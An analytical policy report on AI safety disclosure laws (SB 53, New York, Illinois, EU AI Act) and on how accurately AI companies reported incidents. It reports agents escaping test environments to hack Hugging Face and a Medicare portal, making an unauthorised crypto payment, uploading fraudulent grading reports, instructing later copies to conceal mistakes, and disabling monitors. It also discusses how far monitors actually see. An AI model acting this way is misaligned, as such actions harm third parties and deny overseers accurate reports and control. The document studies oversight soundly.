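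Companies that broke environmental laws fared very differently. The asset manager Mirova summarises a 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, in which the average fine or damages award was $13.2 million and the average bill for clean-up and compliance was $93.6 million. These legal costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, but share prices fell by an average of only 0.62%. One likely reason is that shares react when the news breaks, before investors know how much the company will have to pay. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the fall in value looked like lost reputation, but this reputational loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

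The best explanation for the contrast is that fraud hurts people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't. Suppose a company hides that its gas heaters leak carbon monoxide. Its customers are in danger, so they switch brands once they find out. Now suppose the heaters are safe but the factory secretly poisons a river. Customers have little reason to leave, because the heaters work as well as before and cost the same. People downstream may never have bought a heater, and can only sue or complain to the authorities.

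This greatly affects whether deception pays. If hiding a problem saves a company $30 million and the expected legal penalty is $10 million, the company comes out $20 million ahead if its reputation doesn't suffer. If it also lost 7.5 times the penalty in reputation, as in the accounting cases, the total cost would be $85 million, far more than it saved. When the victims are outsiders, the law has to provide nearly all of the deterrence. Many of the worst harms that AI safety reports cover, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, would also fall largely on people who are not the developer's customers.

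Lawsuits can make up some of the difference. The injury claims over PFOA cost DuPont and Chemours roughly 40 times as much as DuPont's settlement with the EPA. But those payouts depended on a lawyer obtaining DuPont's internal documents and on victims being able to link their illnesses to one chemical.

The environmental study does not isolate the effect of lying, since a company can pollute illegally without giving the authorities false information. Lying to a regulator might damage a company's reputation more than illegal pollution alone, because investors and customers may wonder what else it has lied about. Some deceptions also harm both the public and the company's customers. Exhaust from Volkswagen's cars harmed the public, and the company had also deceived its customers, whose cars did not meet the legal standard.

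Regulators can also deny or suspend the licence of a company they don't trust, which harms it much as losing its reputation would. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit within weeks of the crash, more than a year before Cruise admitted to filing a false report. Because Cruise's business was driverless taxis, the suspension probably hurt it more than the penalties it eventually paid.

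## What must AI companies tell governments about safety?

Frontier AI companies that release models in the US or the European Union have to publish documents and file reports, but they don't need a safety licence. In December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to start on January 1, 2027. Congress hasn't passed a law like these, but bills are pending, and several companies have signed voluntary commitments with the White House.

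The state laws mostly rely on the company's own account of what its tests found, and only Illinois will require an outside audit. They also define a reportable incident so narrowly that California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 does not cover what a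 company says about lesser harms, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of model weights, but the company decides what to say about each. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. However, once a company publishes a framework, failing to follow it is a violation.

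When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card counts if it contains this information. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

The public doesn't see the reports about a company's internal use of its models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The company only has to summarize assessments it has done. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company must report its risk assessments but no minimum standard applies, it has a reason to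 skip them or do them less rigorously. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal use, which limits this problem somewhat.

Under SB 53, any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company that learns more later may amend its report, but the law doesn't require it to.

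A reporting deadline that runs from discovery allows delay. An AI company that took two months to open a formal investigation, as Novartis did, could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until the investigation showed that the event was one.

SB 53 provides for very little checking. OES must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or rerun its tests. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, which could help the state in a lawsuit.

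Employees may therefore be the most likely source of contrary evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law offers no rewards for reporting, although rewards seem to have done more than protection to expose corporate fraud.

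### False statements and the $1 million limit

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban applies to any audience, so it covers blog posts as well as filings.

SB 53's good-faith exception protects a company only if its statement was reasonable as well as sincere. A court could find that the company in the invented example acted unreasonably by leaving out a rerun above its own danger threshold, even if its managers sincerely believed the rerun was flawed. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness.

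SB 53 deals more directly with false statements and late incident reports than with the other three forms of misleading conduct. Selective results and omissions violate the law if they make a statement materially misleading. Rigged tests are harder to punish because the state would have to show that a report was misleading when the law sets no standard for how to test a model. For example, a company that puts little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, can accurately report a low score.

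The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

The limit was $10 million in an earlier draft. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators lowered it to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, added the good-faith exception, and exempted assessments of internal use from public disclosure.

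SB 53 also doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a company hides one incident for three years and that counts as one violation, the penalty can be at most $1 million. The chemicals law that the EPA used against DuPont allowed a penalty of $25,000 for each day of a violation, which adds up to $1 million in 40 days.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much more like SB 53 when the governor signed amendments in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, its ban on misleading statements, and the exception to that ban. The RAISE Act covers developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier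 AI Developers* (2026), so companies based in California must comply too.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. That period can start as soon as a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a slow internal investigation is a weaker excuse for reporting late than it is in California. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must also send the office summaries of internal-use risks every three months unless it agrees to a less frequent schedule, and the office can make rules that require more reporting.

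New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the act was amended, the limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and failing to correct false information in it costs $1,000 a day. This is the only penalty for false information that explicitly grows with time, though it would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million limit for a first false statement about catastrophic risk.

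The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives companies 72 hours to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalty limits that match those in New York's law. Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

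*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. The company hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can forbid the auditor to copy them or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

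The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading statements. It doesn't have to cover incident reports, which are in a separate section of the law. An auditor could therefore confirm compliance with everything in the audit's scope without looking for unreported incidents.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

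The developer also has to test the model using state-of-the-art methods, reduce its risks, keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the code send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally before releasing a model, a report on that model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It includes test results and random samples of the inputs and outputs, so the AI Office can see some of the evidence behind a score. SB 53 requires only summaries. The code also requires outside evaluators in many cases, though there are exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one.

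The code gives companies two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit is €300 million. Negligence is enough, as it was when the Commission fined General Electric over its merger filing. If a company gives false information without a formal request, the Commission would have to show that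 the company broke another duty in the Act, which carries the same maximum fine.

### General laws against deception

SB 53 adds to existing law, so a company could owe more than the act's $1 million limit for a misleading statement.

Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law covers even statements that no law requires, such as test results that an AI company volunteers to a federal agency. It normally wouldn't cover reports that go only to a state agency like OES. Hiding a material fact through a trick or scheme is also a crime, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the fact. A company that volunteers only its good results might therefore escape prosecution.

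The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to prove that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it does not have to prove intent. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception under this ban, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order to stop.

Investors can also sue. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes an investor lawsuit against General Motors and Cruise over the robotaxi crash in San Francisco. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact. In March 2025 a federal court compared such statements with what Cruise had to tell regulators and allowed key claims to proceed. The ruling did not establish that the companies had misled investors.

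Pao and colleagues expect AI companies' safety filings to serve as a similar benchmark. That is plausible for system cards and frameworks, which anyone can read. It is less likely for incident reports and summaries of internal use, because state public records laws exempt them and investors may never learn what they contain.

The same court held that Cruise's claim of "Level 4" autonomy could mislead investors because the term has a technical definition, but that "fully driverless" could not. Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a definition. If AI companies follow this advice, the threat of lawsuits could make their public safety claims vaguer.

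| Law | Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Framework and transparency reports | Public | Framework changes within 30 days; transparency report by release | $1 million per violation | None required |
| SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risks | OES | Every 3 months, or the company's own schedule | $1 million per violation | None required |
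| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | OES, or another authority if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | OES reviews the report |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to another authority if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | The department's AI office reviews the report |
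| Illinois law, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours to another authority if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Both review the report |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Independent audit | Public, emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly; publication within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million | Independent auditor |
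| EU AI Act | Answers to formal requests | European Commission | Set in the request | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission can test the model |
| EU code of practice | Model report | AI Office | Normally before release | Same limit if the company breaches the Act | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Same limit if the company breaches the Act | Commission can demand documents |
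| US criminal code | No false statements | Federal government | None | Usually 5 years in prison | None required |

### The gap in the definition of an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

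Arnold and Llerena explain why lawyers doubted that the definition applied. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth, a model that deceives its own developer, has several conditions that must all be met:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports did not show whether they tried to hide this.
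- It must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- It must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

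The last condition may be easier to meet than they suggest. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the agents appear to have done both. If a model has done this once, that is some evidence that it could do so on a much larger scale. But OpenAI could still have argued that its agents had not deceived it.

Arnold and Llerena make a more general and convincing objection that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated, yet SB 53 makes the requirement to report depend on the answer. Even a required report would have contained little more than a date and a short description. It would not have had to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI noticed the breach, or whether there had been earlier warning signs.

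The gap results partly from a compromise. One change listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York and Illinois then adopted the same definition. New York's new office may be able to require reports of other events through its own rules, although a company could challenge rules that go far beyond the statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three of SB 53's definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

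The EU's code is better in one respect, because it can require companies to report a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt. However, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how that exemption applies to agents that escape from an internal test and attack a real company.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but apparently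 not a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data, or one that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader requirement that companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They also want regulators to have investigative powers. To limit the burden, they would let companies report less urgent events periodically, or send a brief notice first and the details later. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do.

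## How accurate have AI companies' safety disclosures been?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed safety incidents late or incompletely, and they admit much of this. OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It did not tell the Australian government about another break-in until at least four weeks after finding it. More seriously, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no trial has tested the claims.

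Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own reports. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds ends up with more known cases than one that never looks, so the record can't show which company is the most honest.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own timeline of the July 2026 attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's security system flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Staff connected this to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

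OpenAI was therefore quick to disclose the attack once it knew, but slow to find out. It admits that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an analysis of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, reports that no system was monitoring the agents' reasoning during those tests. OpenAI said publicly that its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

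The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, however, its own alert came first and it then contacted Hugging Face. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem late or not at all. Messages between the two companies would probably show which is correct.

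If SB 53 had covered the break-in, whether OpenAI met the 15-day deadline would also have depended on which discovery counted. OpenAI would easily have met it counting from July 20, but would have missed it by more than a month counting from late May. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its team had seen a different and smaller problem in May, since the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

### The Australian Medicare portal

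The second case is worse for OpenAI because it knew about the incident for weeks before telling the victim. On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

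OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until they checked the inbox about 36 hours later.

The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". It disclosed that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read parts of internal files and create a small test file on the server, and it offered a briefing with supporting evidence. It also said OpenAI had found no sign that the model had accessed patient records. None of this appears to have been false. But an agency will treat a tip about a flaw less urgently than a company's report that its own software has broken in.

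The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way (Associated Press, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". The portal involved held statistics rather than personal records, and the deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive". Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

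The 54 days between the break-in and August 12 are easier to excuse than the 29 days that followed. Finding one bad run among billions is hard, but from August 12 OpenAI knew who the victim was and had a written record of what had happened. If the state laws had applied, OpenAI's deadline would have been August 15 in New York and August 27 in California. Neither law applied, because the break-in injured nobody and New York's law had not yet taken effect. OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule, but its report was late by ordinary standards.

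### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI did not publicly disclose that its agents had been writing to outside websites until other people found out. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

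OpenAI responded that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. According to Gizmodo, it said it was "past time for us to define standards" and promised a framework within weeks. The lack of a standard helps explain why nobody knew what to expect from the company. It is a weaker excuse for saying nothing about thousands of posts on someone else's website, because any company could recognise that as a problem without a standard.

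The researchers could check OpenAI's record because the wiki kept an edit history that OpenAI didn't control. Hospital bills provided the same kind of evidence when they revealed unreported falls. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the records of a public website-scanning service and found that AI agents had tried to exploit three providers of public data between May 25 and June 21. Lemieux and Abouzeid explain that all three attempts failed. Transluce linked two of them to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, which is good circumstantial evidence but not an admission.

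Outside records of this kind exist only when an agent interacts with someone else's system. If an agent sabotages a test or deceives its developer inside the company's own network, outsiders may have no wiki history or server log to read.

### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI published the first six incident reports under its new framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

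The four cases OpenAI added that week all dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

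Three incidents have enough dates to separate the time OpenAI took to find the problem from the time it took to tell anyone.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI found it | Time until it told the victim or the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | About 9 days | 1 day |
| Australian Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | About 10 to 14 weeks | About 2 to 6 weeks |

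In all three cases, finding the incident seems to have taken longer than reporting it. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest a weakness in reporting deadlines that start at discovery, because those deadlines limit only the shorter part of the delay. A company could report every incident within 15 days of finding it and still report it three months after it happened. OpenAI's proposal that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation would address the delay before discovery.

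The delays may already be shrinking. In the most recent case on the page, on October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI had published the case by October 16. But the public can't tell whether OpenAI has become faster in general, because the page would not include any October incidents that OpenAI had not yet found.

### California's lawsuit

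California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on November 16. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

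The state's first claim about disclosure is that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. It makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them.

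OpenAI admitted part of this in its August account, saying it ran the hacking tests with weaker safeguards than those on its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards from a test. The dispute is about whether OpenAI had led people to expect stronger safeguards, which depends on the exact wording of its earlier statements. A statement that monitors watched every test would be easy to check against the records, but a general promise to take safety seriously would be hard to prove false.

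The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, OpenAI's answers were incomplete but not necessarily deceptive. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, and an investigator who receives redacted pages at least knows that something is missing, whereas the EPA had no such warning when DuPont allegedly stayed silent.

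OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These statements do not directly answer the allegation about the subpoenas.

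The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law can cover statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. A court could therefore rule for the state because OpenAI's statements were misleading, without finding that the company lied. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them.

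### Why the state counts more than 80

California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state's description is the only source for this admission, so it is less well established than the incidents OpenAI has published. The state's figure and the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October probably don't cover the same kinds of incident, but if all 19 were among the 80 or more, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them.

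OpenAI's page lists cases of "misalignment", which includes behaviour that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The grading model's fraudulent reports are an example, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had lost control of that model under the state's definition. Some published cases may therefore not be among the 80, in which case OpenAI had published an even smaller share of the 80.

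It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 1,200 agents used the message board that OpenAI's models set up before and during the Hugging Face attack, and about 700 took part in the attack. One person could count all of this as one loss of control, while another could count each escape from a test environment separately. If agents escaped ten times through the same flaw, OpenAI might publish one report about the flaw, while the state might record ten losses of control.

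OpenAI was also still searching for old incidents, and had at least another few weeks after October 16 to find them before California filed its complaint. The company chose which cases to publish, and it warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid).

OpenAI gave California a larger number of incidents than it listed publicly, so the gap between the two is not evidence that it deceived a regulator. The relevant question is whether OpenAI withheld important details about the remaining cases after the state had asked for them, as the complaint alleges. A list with a date, a short description and the affected party for each of the 80 incidents would largely resolve this.

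Even a complete list of cases would not show how often models misbehave without the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a rate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave both figures for its own tests in July. With internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

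SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, so a safety disclosure can also be inaccurate if the company doesn't do what it promised in the framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice alleged that OpenAI broke such promises. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law.

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

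OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

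OpenAI's defence has two weak points. First, OpenAI wrote the framework, and SB 53 would have let it change the wording as long as it published the change. It instead explained the unclear rule in the system card for the first model the rule affected, which makes it look as if the company chose the reading it needed. Second, the defence depends on measuring long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for this and relies on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

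However, OpenAI published its interpretation and its reasons when it released the model, so anyone could object. Doing so was much better than quietly ignoring the rule, and makes it harder to argue that OpenAI deceived anyone, even if its interpretation was wrong.

The September complaint is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. It commits the company to rating each new model from tier one to tier three on each of four kinds of risk, including loss of control. But according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for its next three major releases, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, did not mention these tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

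OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular laws. It had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so it wasn't hiding that risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If so, the missing section was about a risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

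This complaint seems stronger than the first because readers can check whether the tiers are in the system cards without deciding how to measure autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, although SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

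### Anthropic's revised account

Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts of past tests in which its Claude models took part in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four such incidents from Anthropic's own reports.

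The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. The model then used login details from one of those computers to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation. Another model identified its target as a real company but treated its access to the system as permission to attack.

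Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, and a later review found a fourth that its first search had missed. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models. It took this view partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, which puts more of the blame on the models.

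The July account was therefore wrong about the number of incidents and too favourable about their cause, though Anthropic never disputed that its models had carried out the attacks. This looks like an honest error combined with an optimistic judgement, since Anthropic kept investigating and published its corrections within about six weeks. Its explanation of the cause was always uncertain because it relied partly on the models' own account of their reasoning. In follow-up experiments, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

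The incidents also raise doubts about the tests that companies describe in system cards. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not flagged this behaviour. A system card can accurately report that an audit found nothing and still leave readers too confident if the audit wasn't able to detect the problem. METR, which evaluates AI models, was reviewing the four incidents when Lemieux and Abouzeid wrote.

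### How much do the companies' monitors see?

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so the accuracy of its disclosures depends on how much activity it monitors. In spring 2026 OpenAI reported that it was using an AI system to review tens of millions of work sessions by its internal coding agents. AI News reported that this monitoring covered more than 99.9% of the agents' activity and that OpenAI had not seen serious problems such as scheming or sabotage in real use.

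These figures covered coding agents that OpenAI's staff used for their work. They did not cover models in training or evaluation, where the Hugging Face agents and many of the later published cases arose. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a monitor checked only 20% of the samples. After six weeks, it detected that some copies of the model had been writing notes to instruct later copies to conceal mistakes.

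The 0.1% figure may well have been correct for the coding agents, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI was monitoring nearly everything its models did. The most informative figure would have been the share of all model activity that it monitored, broken down into work, training and evaluation.

Checking one sample in five is likely to catch frequent misbehaviour but miss rare incidents. If a model misbehaves in ten samples and the monitor recognises every case it checks, the chance of detecting at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If the model misbehaves in only one sample, the chance is 20%. A single break-in can do more harm than hundreds of false notes, so the incidents that partial monitoring is most likely to miss can be among the most harmful.

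According to Forlini, OpenAI had extended its monitoring by October to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts). Full coverage doesn't guarantee detection, and OpenAI also disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California cites this in its complaint.

### Google, Meta and xAI

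The best-known examples from the other large developers involve late or selective safety documents, not escaped agents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. xAI did the same with Grok 4 that summer. A similar delay today could violate SB 53.

Before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta privately tested many variants on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It chose to advertise the high score of a variant tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this.

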